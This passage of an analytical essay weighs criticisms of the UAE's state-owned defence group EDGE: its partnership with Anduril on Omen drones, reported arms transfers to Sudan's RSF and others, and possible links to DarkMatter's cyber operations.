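EDGE's critics often start with its state ownership. Sam Perlo-Freeman of the Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, expects EDGE to act as "an agent of Emirati state policy" because the state owns it. The Intercept article that quotes him, *Anduril Partners With UAE Bomb Maker Accused of Arming Sudan’s Genocide*, contrasts the UAE's political system with Anduril's promise to serve as an "arsenal of democracy". The pressure group Freedom House gave the UAE 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in 2024.

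Common Dreams' *Congress Must Review an Autonomous Weapons Deal Between UAE and US Companies* argues that nobody in the UAE can hold the government to account for how it uses Omen drones, because no parliament reviews its decisions about war. The article asks the US Congress to provide that oversight and to set up a mechanism to stop the drones from reaching militias.

The argument against state ownership depends on what the owner does and whether anyone can stop it. State ownership by itself is a weak objection. The French and Italian governments own large stakes in the arms makers Thales and Leonardo, and few people would call that disqualifying.

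Concern about EDGE's owner also arose in Europe when the group was buying Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of military robots that led an EU-funded defence project. An Estonian official, Martin Jõesaar, told Defense News (*Estonian firm's takeover by Emirati group tests joint EU defense rules*, 2023) that Milrem would keep leading the project and could join future ones if it kept them clearly separate from its non-EU owner. Such rules can limit EDGE's access to particular technology, but they would do little to restrict the UAE's use of drones it had bought for itself.

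EDGE and Anduril did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. In their joint statement, they promised to work with both governments and comply with the law, including trade rules. In Calibre Defence's *Omen UAV unveiled by EDGE and Anduril*, Anduril's Shane Arnott gave a commercial reason for the partnership, calling the companies "kindred spirits" that both invest before customers place orders. Neither the joint statement nor Arnott's explanation addresses the objection about accountability.

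The UAE has a strong case that it needs weapons for its own defence. Rashid (2026) reports in *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE’s fast-growing arms industry* that Iran fired thousands of drones and hundreds of missiles into Emirati airspace after US and Israeli strikes in February 2026. EDGE's factories moved to three shifts a day, and some employees slept on the factory floor. Khaled Al Zaabi, one of the group's presidents, called the first attacks "a do-or-die moment for us". The need for defence explains why the UAE wants drones like Omen, but has little bearing on whether it would pass them on.

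### The argument from arms transfers

The evidence on where the UAE's weapons have gone is more specific. Much of it concerns Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a militia fighting the national army, have massacred civilians in Darfur. The table lists the main cases from The Intercept's article on the Anduril deal.

| EDGE company | Goods | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Nimr | Armoured vehicles | RSF in Sudan |
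| Adasi | Its name on crates of mortar ammunition | RSF in Sudan |
| International Golden Group | Tens of thousands of mortar rounds | RSF in Sudan |
| International Golden Group | Hundreds of thousands of rounds of ammunition | Libya, despite an arms embargo |
| Caracal | Pistols | UAE-backed fighters in Yemen |
| Al Tariq | Guided bombs | Ethiopian air force |

Some of these cases are more damaging than others. Footage of an armoured vehicle with the RSF is good evidence of who made the vehicle, but someone other than the manufacturer may have delivered it. Selling bombs to Ethiopia's air force is different from arming a militia, however the bombs were used, because the air force belongs to a government. The United Nations reported the Libyan shipments in 2013, six years before EDGE existed, so the critics who cite them are holding EDGE responsible for the conduct of a company it later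 absorbed.

Jean-Baptiste Gallopin of Human Rights Watch told The Intercept that the RSF had widely used Nimr's vehicles in Sudan. In 2024, a UN panel judged allegations that the UAE was backing the RSF to be credible. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that two US intelligence bodies, one in the State Department and one in the Pentagon, agreed that the UAE was supplying the militia with weapons, vehicles and ammunition.

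The UAE has repeatedly denied arming the RSF. This is hard to reconcile with so many separate findings unless intermediaries took the goods to Sudan without the government's knowledge, which seems unlikely for shipments on this scale.

Nathaniel Raymond, who leads a Yale research laboratory that monitors the war, called Anduril's partnership with EDGE "mind-boggling". He argued that the intelligence findings should trigger the Leahy Act, which restricts US assistance to foreign forces that commit serious abuses. It is unclear whether the act would apply to a commercial joint venture.

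Common Dreams goes further and predicts that Omen drones will be passed on as the armoured vehicles were, perhaps even to Russian mercenaries. The record makes a transfer to allied militias a reasonable fear. But the drones may be easier to control than trucks or mortar rounds because they depend on American software, Lattice, which Anduril will keep updating and might be able to stop supporting. Much depends on the conditions of the US approval, which are not public.

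### Continuity with DarkMatter

A third possible argument is that customers and governments should distrust EDGE's cyber work because some of DarkMatter's people and products are now in EDGE. No critic appears to have made this argument publicly. The Intercept reported on DarkMatter in 2016, but its article on the Anduril deal mentions neither DarkMatter nor Project Raven, although it names Al Bannai twice. Common Dreams does not mention them either.

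The nearest precedent is EFF's 2019 campaign against trusting DarkMatter's web certificates, but it was directed at DarkMatter when Al Bannai still owned the company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has traced DarkMatter's products to DIGITAL14 and KATIM but has not used this link to make a case against EDGE.

The omission is understandable in articles about drones. Omen's software comes from California, and the critics have much more direct evidence about arms in Sudan. DarkMatter's history would be more relevant to KATIM's phones, whose buyers have to trust the people who write the updates. To make that case, a critic would need to show that someone involved in Raven's hacking, or some of its tools, had moved to KATIM. Nilesh Patel, the executive known to have moved from DarkMatter to DIGITAL14 with the Katim brand, ran the secure communications business. The men who admitted to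 hacking in the 2021 settlement have no documented role at EDGE.
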